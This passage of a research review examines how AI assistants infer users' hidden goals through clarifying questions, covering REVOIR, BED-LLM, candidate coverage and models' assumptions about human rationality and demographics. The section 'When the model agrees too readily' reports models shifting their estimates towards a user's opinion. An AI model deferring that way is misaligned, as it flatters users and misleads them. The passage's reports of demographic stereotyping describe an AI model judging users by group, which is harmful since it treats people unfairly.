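| Information gain minus costs | 0.540 | 5.3 | 0.577 | 6.9 |
| REVOIR | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.569 | 3.6 |

The scores are close together. Even a version of ReAct that was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored just 0.619. REVOIR's clearest advantage is that it needed less help once users could make corrections. With the largest word limits, its total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9. ReAct's total rose, and the total for the method that asks until it is certain tripled, because that method can't take into account that a correction may take less effort than another question. With its smallest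 limits, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

REVOIR uses 11,000 to 22,000 tokens per conversation, compared with fewer than 3,000 for ReAct. Running ReAct 20 times and combining the results gave a higher score than REVOIR without corrections, 0.564, but took 74,000 tokens.

When users couldn't make corrections, REVOIR scored higher than every form of ReAct with both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini. Choosing questions by information gain scored slightly higher than REVOIR, but GPT-5.4-mini needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as with REVOIR when it used information gain or asked until it was certain. When users could make corrections, REVOIR scored highest.

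When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, its direct answers, given without asking questions, beat all the interactive methods, apparently because they covered several interpretations at once. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. The scoring doesn't penalise extra length, so this strategy may score better than a reader would rate it. The strategy is also consistent with value of information, since a question has little value if one reply serves every likely goal. It doesn't work when the assistant has to make a single choice, such as which cake to buy.

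More reasoning didn't make models better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Scores improved only slightly and inconsistently, and above the "low" setting the model asked very few questions. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models spend the extra effort improving their answer to the question as they understand it, rather than checking whether they have understood it. These were all small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

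### Household preferences

The other test, ADAPT, is closer to inferring what a person wants. An assistant in a simulated home has to prepare meals such as an omelette for someone with hidden preferences, like non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the final result satisfies. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
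| REVOIR with example profiles, familiar users | 58.8% |
| REVOIR with example profiles, new users | 56.0% |
| REVOIR without examples, familiar users | 51.5% |
| REVOIR without examples, new users | 49.5% |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |

The fine-tuned model asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR did with examples. An assistant that always asked before acting did about as well as REVOIR did without examples, but asked 11 times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question very low here, at 0.0005, so REVOIR asked few questions mainly because it estimated that more would bring little improvement.

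The example profiles in REVOIR's prompt belong to the familiar users, so the prompt already contains the right preferences for those users. The 56.0% for new users is therefore the fairer figure. REVOIR did only slightly worse with new users, so the examples seem to help mostly by showing what kinds of preferences people have.

The results also don't show how much of the improvement comes from calculating the value of questions. Some of it comes from keeping a separate belief about each part of the person's preferences, which helped substantially. The main comparison also doesn't include a version of REVOIR that chooses questions by information gain instead. REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts cooking, while the other methods can ask as they go. The researchers consider this a disadvantage for REVOIR, since it can't ask about problems that come up later.

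### Looking one question ahead

REVOIR values each question as if it will act as soon as it gets the answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant could ask whether any guest has an allergy and, if so, to what. If a "yes" to the first question doesn't tell the assistant which ingredient to avoid, it will buy the same cake as before, so the question has no value on its own, even though the two together could prevent a serious mistake. Information gain would assign the first question some value because it reduces uncertainty, but BED-LLM also chooses one question at a time and can miss good sequences. Looking several questions ahead would fix this, but the number of simulated conversations grows very quickly with each step.

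The calculation also depends on how well the model predicts people's answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by making the simulated user reply "I don't remember exactly" or something equally unhelpful 20% of the time, without changing REVOIR's assumption that users answer properly. REVOIR kept the highest score when corrections weren't possible, and it still performed well at much higher rates of unhelpful replies. But these replies were random, whereas someone who misunderstands the question, or gives the answer she thinks is expected, will mislead the assistant more consistently.

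Simulated users can also accept or reject different answers than real users would. In a small check, people read 89 of the conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user 72 times. When the simulated user accepted an answer, people usually did too, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users might make fewer corrections than the tests assume. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

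## Whether the right goal is among the candidates

An assistant that chooses questions by information gain can only distinguish between goals already on its list. Suppose its two candidates are "cheapest" and "fewest calories", and it considers asking the shopper whether she avoids dairy. If a yes has a probability of 5% under either goal, neither answer would change the assistant's belief, so the question has zero information gain. Its value of information is also zero, because the assistant would buy the same products after either answer. Because avoiding dairy is missing from the list, the assistant assigns no value to the question that would reveal it.

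This problem remains with a language model because the assistant can only weigh the goals that the model has written, even though the model could write "no dairy" or any other wish that someone can put into words. REVOIR holds five possible meanings at a time, and BED-LLM's target is at least 15 candidates in 20 Questions and at least five in its film test. Until the model proposes new candidates, such a list behaves like any fixed hypothesis space.

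### What a model could write and what it writes

Poetry shows how large the gap can be between what a model can write and what it usually writes. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that all the models it studied write poems that resemble each other, haiku more so than couplets. Their rhymes look so repetitive that the researchers at first doubted whether the models could rhyme at all. But when the researchers looked at a large enough collection of poems, they found that the models also used many rarer words and rhymes, though seldom.

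*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on puzzles with a complete list of valid answers. In one puzzle, the model sees a stack of blocks from above and proposes what the stack might look like. If four squares are occupied and each column can be one to three blocks high, there are 3⁴ = 81 valid answers. The benchmark records how many proposals are valid, how many are new, and what share of the full list the model finds. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest of 2025. As the list grew longer, the models often kept producing valid answers, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the list.

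The reason is simple arithmetic. If a model proposes goal g with probability q(g), the chance that g appears at least once in N independent draws is

1 − (1 − q(g))ᴺ

A goal with a 1% probability per draw has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten draws and a 63% chance in a hundred. Chen and colleagues also show that if a model's K most likely answers have a total probability of α, the expected number of different answers in N draws is at most K + N(1 − α). If five goals take up 98% of the probability, a hundred draws will produce at most seven different goals on average, even if the model could write thousands.

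Some goals may have no chance of appearing among the candidates. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR generates five candidates at a temperature of zero, which means that the model always writes the most probable next word. Prompting it again with the same conversation should therefore give the same five, so a missing goal could appear only if the prompt or the conversation changed.

These puzzles are a harsher test than an assistant faces. Even a sampler equally likely to draw every answer on a long list would find only about 63% of them if it made as many independent draws as there were answers. An assistant also needs only the goal of the person it is helping, or one close enough to lead to the same action, rather than every goal that fits the evidence. Common goals are both easier to propose and more likely to be right, so a narrow range of proposals mostly harms people who want something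 unusual.

### Thirty science questions

The most direct test of coverage in a goal-inference system is a small side experiment on GOOD. Ma and colleagues treated the possible answers to 30 multiple-choice science questions as candidate goals. In one version, each of the five options appeared in four different wordings, so the 20 candidates always included the right answer. In the other, the system generated ten candidates from the question alone, so the right answer could be missing. The table shows how often each method's top choice was correct, averaged over three runs.

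| Method | Right answer guaranteed | Candidates generated |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 100% | 33.3% |
| Pick the most likely, GPT-5.4-mini | 58.9% | 32.2% |
| Pick the most likely, GPT-4.1-mini | 63.3% | 34.4% |
| Give each candidate a probability, GPT-5.4-mini | 61.1% | 26.7% |
| Give each candidate a probability, GPT-4.1-mini | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Answer directly, with no candidates | not applicable | 36.7% |
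| Answer from a summary, with no candidates | not applicable | 33.3% |

Pairwise comparison was far better than the other methods when the right answer was on the list, but it lost this advantage when the system had to write the list itself. In that case, none of the ranking methods beat a model that simply answered the question. This suggests that better ranking can't make up for poor candidates. It would also explain why pairwise comparisons added little in tests of the whole assistant, where a language model proposes all the goals.

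However, a method can fail in the right-hand column for two reasons. The right answer may be missing, or it may be on the list but ranked too low:

accuracy = P(right answer is listed) × P(it ranks first, if listed)

A score of 33% could mean that a third of the lists contained the right answer and the ranking always put it first, or that two thirds contained it and the ranking put it first half the time. Counting the lists that contained the right answer would distinguish these cases.

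The sample also has only 30 questions. The best and worst scores in the right-hand column differ by three questions, and a method with a true accuracy of 88% would have a small chance of getting all 30 right.

Science questions are also a poor stand-in for goals. A model can fail because it doesn't know the science, and a question that begins "Which of the following" may have no clear answer without its options. A shopper's wishes are usually more ordinary, and she provides new clues whenever she speaks. The fall from 100% to 33% therefore shows that coverage can be the bottleneck, but not how often it is for a shopping assistant.

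### How narrow the samples are

Choudhury and colleagues, who developed BED-LLM, saw the same narrowness in 20 Questions. After two questions and answers, they drew 200 independent guesses about a famous person from the model. They prompted it to brainstorm a varied pool first, choose a random person who fitted the answers, and avoid the most obvious celebrities. The guesses were still concentrated on a few prominent figures, such as Vincent van Gogh. They found that the model's prior typically puts far too much probability on a small number of hypotheses, even with careful prompting and a high temperature.

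Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of the possible next words, but only gradually. If one word is 1,000 times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 1.3 reduces the ratio to about 200 and a temperature of 2 to about 32. Higher temperatures also make nonsensical words more probable, so a designer can't keep raising the temperature.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 100 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot. Each request had many possible good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They generated 50 answers to each request with every model and compared the answers' embeddings in pairs. In 79% of cases, the average similarity was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different requests. For the metaphor, the answers from 25 models formed two main clusters,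 one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

The team also tried min-p sampling, which removes words much less likely than the most likely one, so the temperature can be raised with less nonsense. At a temperature of 2, the share with a similarity above 0.8 was still 61%. Switching to another model may not help much either, because the average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

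Two answers can score as similar even when their goals differ in an important way, such as a cake with or without dairy. Answers to the same request can also score as similar just because they share a subject, and Jiang and colleagues caution that the random pairs aren't a matched comparison. The study shows that repeated sampling returns to the same themes, but it can't show how many distinct goals an assistant would miss.

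### Getting more varied candidates

Generating candidates in a single list works better than drawing them separately, because the model can take earlier entries into account when it writes the next one. Choudhury and colleagues do this in BED-LLM, prompting the model to find features the clues leave open and vary the candidates along them. In 20 Questions they use a temperature of 1.3. If too few candidates survive the check against earlier answers, the program tries again with the survivors kept in the prompt, for up to three attempts in total. Some models benefited more from a higher temperature and others from more attempts. The 20 Questions results don't show how much the added variety helps, because the version that used the model's raw guesses also lacked the check against earlier answers.

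REVOIR's household test gives cleaner evidence for a different method. One version of the assistant keeps six complete profiles of the person's preferences, which cover only a few of the possible combinations. The other keeps a separate probability for each preference. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that, without example profiles, the first version satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences and the second satisfied 49% to 52%. The second version's prompt also tells the model to consider every part of the breakfast, not just the requested dish, so some of the gain may come from a broader search.

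Examples of other people's preferences helped the version with complete profiles almost as much, raising it to between 48% and 50%. Both new users and those whose profiles were in the prompt benefited, although results for new users varied widely between test splits. The model received the same examples when proposing and scoring profiles, so better scoring could explain part of the improvement. Still, including a few real profiles in the prompt is an easy way to give a model examples of wishes it tends to leave out.

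### Simulated users with guessable goals

Coverage in a test depends on where the users' goals come from. Suppose a shopping assistant's language model nearly always proposes the same five goals. If another language model invents the test users, perhaps 95% of them will have one of those goals. If only 60% of real shoppers do, measured coverage will be 95% even though the assistant misses the goals of 40% of real shoppers.

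Language models helped write the goals in several of these tests. OpenAI's o3 generated BED-LLM's list of 100 animals, while the celebrities and things came from an earlier study. Animals were the easiest category for all six models that played the game with BED-LLM, which is what one would expect if models more easily guess items that another model generated. But yes-or-no questions may also suit animals better, and the list does include obscure species such as the uakari, a South American monkey.

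The film test is better because it started from real people's ratings, but o3 was prompted to write profiles covering genres, themes and tones, without naming films or characters. Its profile of someone who gives top marks to every Star Trek film and dislikes other science fiction might describe a fan of thoughtful space adventures with mixed feelings about the genre. A language model can propose that goal more easily than "anything with Captain Picard", but it isn't what the person wants.

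Using human participants doesn't solve the problem if researchers assign their goals. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against people's judgments, nine annotators read the goal they were supposed to have in mind and judged whether the assistant's answer would have satisfied them. This tests whether the simulator accepts the right answers, but it can't test whether the assistant would have thought of a goal the annotators came up with themselves.

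The studies of OPEN and GATE used people's own preferences, but they measured prediction accuracy and did not check whether the candidates included the reasons behind people's choices. A direct test would have people write down their goals before they talk to the assistant, then count how often the candidates include those goals after each turn. It would also need independent judges to decide when a candidate is close enough to a written goal, since a language model might too readily count its own paraphrase as a match.

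### When different models ask and answer

Using different models for the assistant and the user is a partial safeguard. Choudhury and colleagues did this for both tasks. BED-LLM kept its lead over the other methods in 20 Questions, and in the film test its advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. BED-LLM therefore doesn't depend on a user who answers exactly as its own model would predict.

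This addresses errors in the model of human behaviour more than missing goals. Changing the model that answers "Is it European?" doesn't change the hidden celebrity, and o3's film profiles also stayed the same. Different models may also make the same errors. Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, so a questioner and answerer from different companies may still share assumptions about what people like.

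REVOIR's tests have the same limit. Its internal model of the user has a different prompt and runs on a different language model from the simulated user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also raised the share of unhelpful replies to as much as 90%, which hurt the ReAct methods more than REVOIR. But the user's intended meaning still came from the same dataset.

### Proposing again after each turn

GOOD, REVOIR and BED-LLM all generate new candidates as the conversation continues. This is the most natural way to add a missing goal, because an answer can make an unlikely goal obvious. If the shopper says she can't have butter, almost any language model will generate "no dairy" as a candidate on the next turn.

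Getting her to state her goal is difficult, because an assistant that considers only price and calories will tend to ask about those, and her answers will then suggest more goals of the same kind. BED-LLM can generate possible questions by showing the model the current candidates and requesting questions that split them evenly, or by showing it only the conversation. Choudhury and colleagues warn that the first method may fit the questions too closely to the current list. They use the second for films, but the program still scores every question against the current list, so a question about an unlisted goal may never be chosen.

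An assistant could avoid this problem by asking one or two open-ended questions that it doesn't score, such as "Is there anything you don't eat?" BED-LLM's film questions leave less room for unexpected answers, but their last option is always "none of the above". If the user picks it, the assistant learns that its other options were wrong and can take that into account when it generates the next batch of candidates.

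The main comparisons for these three systems don't include a version that keeps its first list of candidates, so they can't show how often a later turn adds a goal missing from that list. When Choudhury and colleagues extended 20 Questions to 50 turns with one model, most methods eventually found the easier targets and BED-LLM's lead shrank. More answers evidently help, but few shoppers would answer 50 questions.

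### Leaving room for "none of these"

An assistant can also reserve some probability for every listed goal being wrong. REVOIR's question-answering version doesn't, because the weights of its listed candidates always add up to one. If it divides each rating by the total, ratings of 9, 3 and 3 become 60%, 20% and 20%, and so do ratings of 3, 1 and 1. The assistant ends up with the same probabilities in both cases, even though only the first set contains a candidate that fits well.

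GOOD can at least detect that all its candidates fit badly. When the language model rates two candidates as equally unlikely, both lose the comparison, so it's possible that no candidate passes the certainty threshold. The main experiments don't include a version of GOOD without this rule.

Another option is to add an explicit "none of these" candidate. Whether such a candidate works depends on what it predicts. Take the dairy-avoiding shopper again, and suppose each of her choices is between a product with dairy and one without. "Cheapest" and "fewest calories" start at 45% each and give every dairy-free choice a probability of 0.4 and 0.7, as before. "None of these" starts at 10%. It could predict that she chooses at random, or that she has a steady habit of unknown strength. In the second case, if every rate of choosing dairy-free products is equally likely at the start, the probability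 of n such choices in a row is 1/(n + 1). The table shows the probability of "none of these" under each assumption:

| Dairy-free choices seen | Random choice | Steady unknown habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 80% |
| 24 | under 0.01% | 98% |

If "none of these" is modeled as random choice, the assistant soon rules it out, even though it is true, because the wrong goal, "fewest calories", predicts her choices better than chance. If it is modeled as a steady habit instead, the assistant comes to favor it, because the habit model can learn to predict what she does without having to explain why.

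But the assistant can notice this habit only if it records whether each product contains dairy, not just prices and calories. Reserving probability for a missing goal therefore works best when the assistant keeps a rich description of what the person chose, including features that are irrelevant to its current candidate goals.

### Treating poor fit as an alarm

The assistant can check whether its best candidate fits well enough, rather than adding another. Bobu and colleagues tested this with people and a robot that had a few fixed features. For goals written as sentences, BED-LLM's filter is the closest to this check, because it tests each candidate against a fixed threshold, a probability of 0.2 for every observed answer, instead of comparing it with the others.

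This catches clear contradictions but not small, consistent mismatches. Each of the shopper's dairy-free choices has a probability of 0.7 under "fewest calories", so that goal would pass the filter every time, even after a hundred of them. Detecting this kind of error requires considering the choices together. If "fewest calories" were right, she would pick a product with dairy about three times in ten, and the probability of 24 dairy-free choices in a row would be only about 1 in 5,000. REVOIR could add a simpler check by looking at its highest rating before scaling and, if that rating is low, generating new candidates or asking an open question. Its published tests don't include such a check.

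A test that flags a missing goal when no candidate explains the evidence well can fail if the language model writes a goal that fits the evidence too closely. "Wants oat milk and sorbet" perfectly explains a basket containing oat milk and sorbet, so the test flags nothing, but that goal doesn't help choose a cake for the shopper. Checking each candidate against choices the model hadn't seen when it wrote that candidate would expose some of these overly specific goals.

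When only one candidate is left, BED-LLM also asks whether it is right instead of assuming so. If the answer is "no", the model takes that into account when it proposes new candidates. A shopping assistant could use the same safeguard by asking, "Are you trying to cut calories?" before it fills the basket. The shopper could then reject that goal and say she wants to avoid dairy, even if that was never among the candidates.

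## Assumptions about people that come with the model

Even when "no dairy" is on the list of possible goals, the assistant has to judge how probable that goal is and how well it explains what the shopper does. If a language model makes those judgments, they reflect what it has learned about people, such as how carefully they choose and what people in a certain country usually want. No designer wrote these assumptions down, and they can lead the model to assign the right goal a very low probability.

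### Turning a mistake into a preference

Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest oat milk, misreads a shelf label and picks up a carton of brand A that costs more per litre than the one beside it. Her assistant considers two goals, "cheapest" with a prior of 90% and "brand A" with 10%. Under each goal, the better carton is worth one unit of value more than the other. The noisily rational model then gives "brand A" these probabilities:

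| Mistakes in a row | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 94% | over 99.99% |

An assistant that expects people to choose reliably (β = 5) becomes almost sure that a shopper is loyal to brand A after she buys it once by mistake. One correct choice would cancel that evidence, so the mistake does harm only if the assistant acts before she makes one. But if she always compares prices per carton, and brand A's cartons are smaller, she will repeat the mistake. Lowering β would then only delay the wrong conclusion.

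In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how rational language models expect people to be. They used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, from a large dataset of choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They prompted five models to predict what a participant would choose: two sizes of Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then compared the models' predictions with people's real choices and with expected-value theory, which predicts that people always pick the gamble with the higher average payoff.

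People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected-value theory. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the theory and 0.61 with the choices. Without written reasoning, these correlations were 0.28 and 0.48. Reasoning therefore made the predictions more accurate overall, but it also made people look far more consistent with the theory than they were. When prompted to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

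Random slips alone wouldn't explain a correlation as low as 0.48. If people picked the better gamble 75% of the time on every problem, the correlation would still be close to 1, so their departures from the theory must vary from problem to problem. Some of these departures may reflect preferences the assistant should learn, rather than mistakes. For example, someone who takes a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $11 may dislike risk.

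In a second study, Liu and colleagues had the models infer preferences from choices. The models read about people choosing between sets of sweets, or between sets of electric shocks, and ranked the choices by how strongly they suggested that the person liked a particular item. For example, taking one sweet instead of two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it instead of one. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. People's rankings for sweets were almost identical to those of a rational model.

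GPT-4o's rankings agreed with those of human observers, but the study didn't compare either with anyone's real tastes, so it doesn't show whether they were right about the person making the choice.

### Newer models

All five of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and two papers from January 2026 seem to disagree about what has changed since. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models which reason before answering choose the option with the higher expected gain unless instructed otherwise. They measured Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in detail. It switched sharply from the safe option to the gamble as soon as the gamble's average payoff was higher, and showed little of people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But it nearly always avoided gambles with unknown odds.

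In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models classic questions from psychology experiments. On questions about preferences, such as whether to take $500 for sure or a 50% chance of $1,000, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question out of six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, which test how well someone interprets statistical evidence, more advanced models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of these ten questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

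The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because Bini and colleagues, who began their study in 2023, tested chat models without the built-in reasoning of the models that Tak and colleagues examined. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the two kinds of model directly, using 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a program that maximises average payoff, while the correlations for the leading conversational models stayed below 0.5. Neither kind closely resembled people, with the best match to human choices only 0.42. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for the difference between the two kinds. However, the study used variations on just three pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out people's departures from the theory, so the gap would probably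 be smaller for everyday choices.

These three papers record a model's own choices. A model could maximise its own winnings and still correctly predict that a shopper won't do the same. The evidence on predictions is thinner, but it points in the same direction. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and having it answer new ones as that person. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers tended to show more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they imitated.

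Those studies also show why classic questions are a poor test. In a well-known experiment, the twins were strongly influenced by which option was preselected, as people are, but in a new experiment on the same effect they weren't. The model had probably learned the well-known result from its training text, and the same could be true of the classic questions that Bini and colleagues used.

Newer models aren't always better at predicting imperfect people. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared models' and people's estimates of how games would turn out. It reports that GPT-5 was poor at matching people's estimates when these weren't mathematically optimal, whereas o3, an older OpenAI model, adapted better to what people consider reasonable play.

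The most recent evidence comes from a study of shopping choices, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026). It had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat, others as routine. According to the economic theory tested in the study, people pay more attention to quality and less to price when they think of a purchase as a treat.

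Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat or something similar, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. But when Sun and colleagues varied the prices and qualities for ten of the models, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both expected shifts in attention. Larger models and written reasoning didn't reliably help. The comparison relies on theory and earlier studies of people, not on new participants, so it can't show exactly how much the models differ from human shoppers.

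This matters because inferring a goal depends on the reason for a choice. If a shopper buys expensive jam as a treat, the assistant has to work out whether she will also want expensive flour. A model that correctly predicts she will buy the jam, but for the wrong reason, could make the wrong prediction about the flour.

Models are better than people at calculation, but they differ in other ways too. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies of strategic games and found that models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than human players. An assistant that expects people to play as models do might see a deliberate preference in an ordinary selfish choice.

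### Whose wishes the model expects

A prior also contains expectations about what people want, and the best checks compare these with what real people say. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) did this in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using a long-running survey of American attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. They gave four models a respondent's age, sex, education and similar details, and had them predict that person's answers. For comparison, they built a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same details.

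The best model only matched the lookup table on American attitudes, at 58.9% accuracy. It was right 27.7% of the time on values across countries, compared with 38.8% for the table. The models were better at predicting the distribution of a whole population's answers, especially when they gave a probability for each answer. A language model can therefore be reasonably good at predicting what people want in general but poor at predicting what a particular person wants.

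The models also relied far too much on which group someone belonged to. Chen and colleagues measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. More capable models did no better and often did worse.

Suppose half of all people have a wish, and the population is split into two equal groups. With a share of 1.5%, 56% of one group and 44% of the other have the wish. With a share of 67%, the figures are 91% and 9%. If the wish is "no dairy" and the shopper belongs to the second group, an assistant that assumes 67% when the true share is 1.5% starts with prior odds nearly eight times too low. In the first section's example, each choice favoured "no dairy" over "fewest calories" by 0.95 to 0.7, so the shopper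 would have to make about seven extra choices to overcome the stereotype.

Pew Research Center found that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups and also understate how much people disagree. A model can do both if it gives nearly everyone within a group the same opinion. Its answers then vary too little overall, and group membership explains most of the variation that remains. Pew also found that the estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

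*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on a map of cultural values based on international surveys. When a prompt asked for the answers of a "typical person", the models' answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming another country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's position, but not far enough to reach it.

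The prior can also be out of date. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B could predict how the importance of religion had changed between surveys. The model underestimated the change in the United States, missed a change in Australia by predicting none, and got the direction wrong for India. When a prompt gave no date, more than half of each tested model's predictions fitted an earlier survey better than the newest one.

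Models can do well when the prompt contains relevant data. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) looked at the gap between people's own willingness to pay for climate action and what they think others would pay. Claude's estimates of this gap for 125 countries correlated with survey results at 0.77. But the prompt included each country's average willingness to pay, which is one of the two quantities that define the gap. The result is therefore better evidence for giving a model local statistics than for relying on what it already contains.

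A shopping assistant may have a user's name, previous messages and writing style, but it usually isn't given her demographic details. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested how such cues change the advice three models give on health, salaries and the law. The correct advice didn't depend on the user's race or gender.

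Typically Black and typically White names changed the advice in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.99), so names alone produced little evidence of bias. Explicit labels and African American dialect had different effects, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference between Black and White users changed with the cue. An audit that only swaps names could therefore miss an assistant treating people differently because of how they write. The study measured advice, not predictions of what users want, so we can't tell from it how often these cues would lead an assistant to infer the wrong goal.

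### When the model agrees too readily

A user's opinion can also shift the model's estimates more than it should. In the BASIL tests, Atwell and colleagues compared a model's estimate from the evidence alone with its estimates after it read the same opinion from a stranger and then from the user.

They measured the difference between the last two estimates in log-odds. Converted into probabilities, a model at 50% after hearing the stranger's opinion would move to these levels if the same opinion came from the user:

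| Model | Average extra shift in log-odds | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 52% |

The extra shift was small in the two commercial models, but opinions still influenced both. GPT-4o-mini moved four times as much when it first read the stranger's view as when that view was attributed to the user. Deference sometimes reduced errors because some models had reacted too little to the evidence. The user's opinion pushed them further in the right direction, though it would push them just as readily in the wrong one.

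Applying this to goals requires some care, because the user in the BASIL tasks has no special knowledge of the outcomes, while a shopper knows more than a stranger about what she wants. Her word should therefore count for more, and a statement like "I can't eat dairy" deserves almost complete trust.

The assistant risks reading too much into tentative remarks and into agreement with something it has just suggested. Suppose a shopper says "I suppose I'm just trying to save money", and someone who wants the cheapest products is three times as likely to say this as someone avoiding dairy. From equal priors, the probability that she wants the cheapest products should rise to 75%, but with the extra shift of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it would rise to 85%. If the assistant then suggests a cheap cheese and she politely says it looks fine, that probability may rise further, although she has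 said nothing about dairy.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

As the first section noted, an assistant can't escape these problems by learning from a person's behaviour how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument treats a person as a reward R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same one. Take the shopper who keeps buying the more expensive oat milk:

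| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly what she buys | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what she buys | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Follows fixed habits |
| The lowest price | Sensibly, but misreads labels |

When fully spelled out, all four accounts predict the same purchases in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help us choose between them. Favouring the simplest account doesn't identify the right one either. Once a program describes her behaviour, each of the first three accounts needs only a few more lines of code. The fourth, which most people would find the most sensible, has to specify both a goal and a particular kind of mistake, so it may well be more complicated.

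What an observer can learn about a person's goals depends on what it assumes about her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines this for someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If the observer assumes only that her choices eventually become nearly as good as possible on average, it can learn her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If it makes a stronger assumption, similar to the noisily rational model, it can estimate her whole reward, and the possible error depends on how often she has been in each situation.

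Every method needs some assumptions about people, so an objection to a language model's assumptions has to be that they are wrong or hard to correct. The results on gambles show that they can be wrong, but also that researchers can check them against real choices. A language model can even put the fourth account into words as a candidate: "wants the lowest price but compares cartons instead of litres". The assistant would still need data about people to know how common that mistake is.

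People make a similar assumption about one another. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people interpreted others' choices as almost perfectly rational and predicted that others would be more neutral about risk than they are. An assistant therefore has good reason to expect rational choices when someone is trying to communicate. If a shopper holds up a carton to show what she likes, she expects the assistant to treat the choice as deliberate. When she is just shopping, she isn't trying to communicate, and overestimating her rationality as other people do doesn't make the assistant more accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to match what people expect of each other and one to match what they do.

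### What a strong prior is worth

The best argument for a learned prior is that people won't answer many questions. If every question splits the remaining probability in half, it takes about log₂(1/P) answers to single out a goal with prior P. Suppose there are 1,024 possible goals, and the model predicts that eight of them are common. The table compares three priors. The last two columns give the average number of answers needed, depending on how many people really have one of those eight goals.

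| Prior | Common goal | Other goal | Average if 90% have a common goal | Average if 40% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goals equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% on the common goals | 3.2 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% on the common goals | 3.0 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 13.2 |

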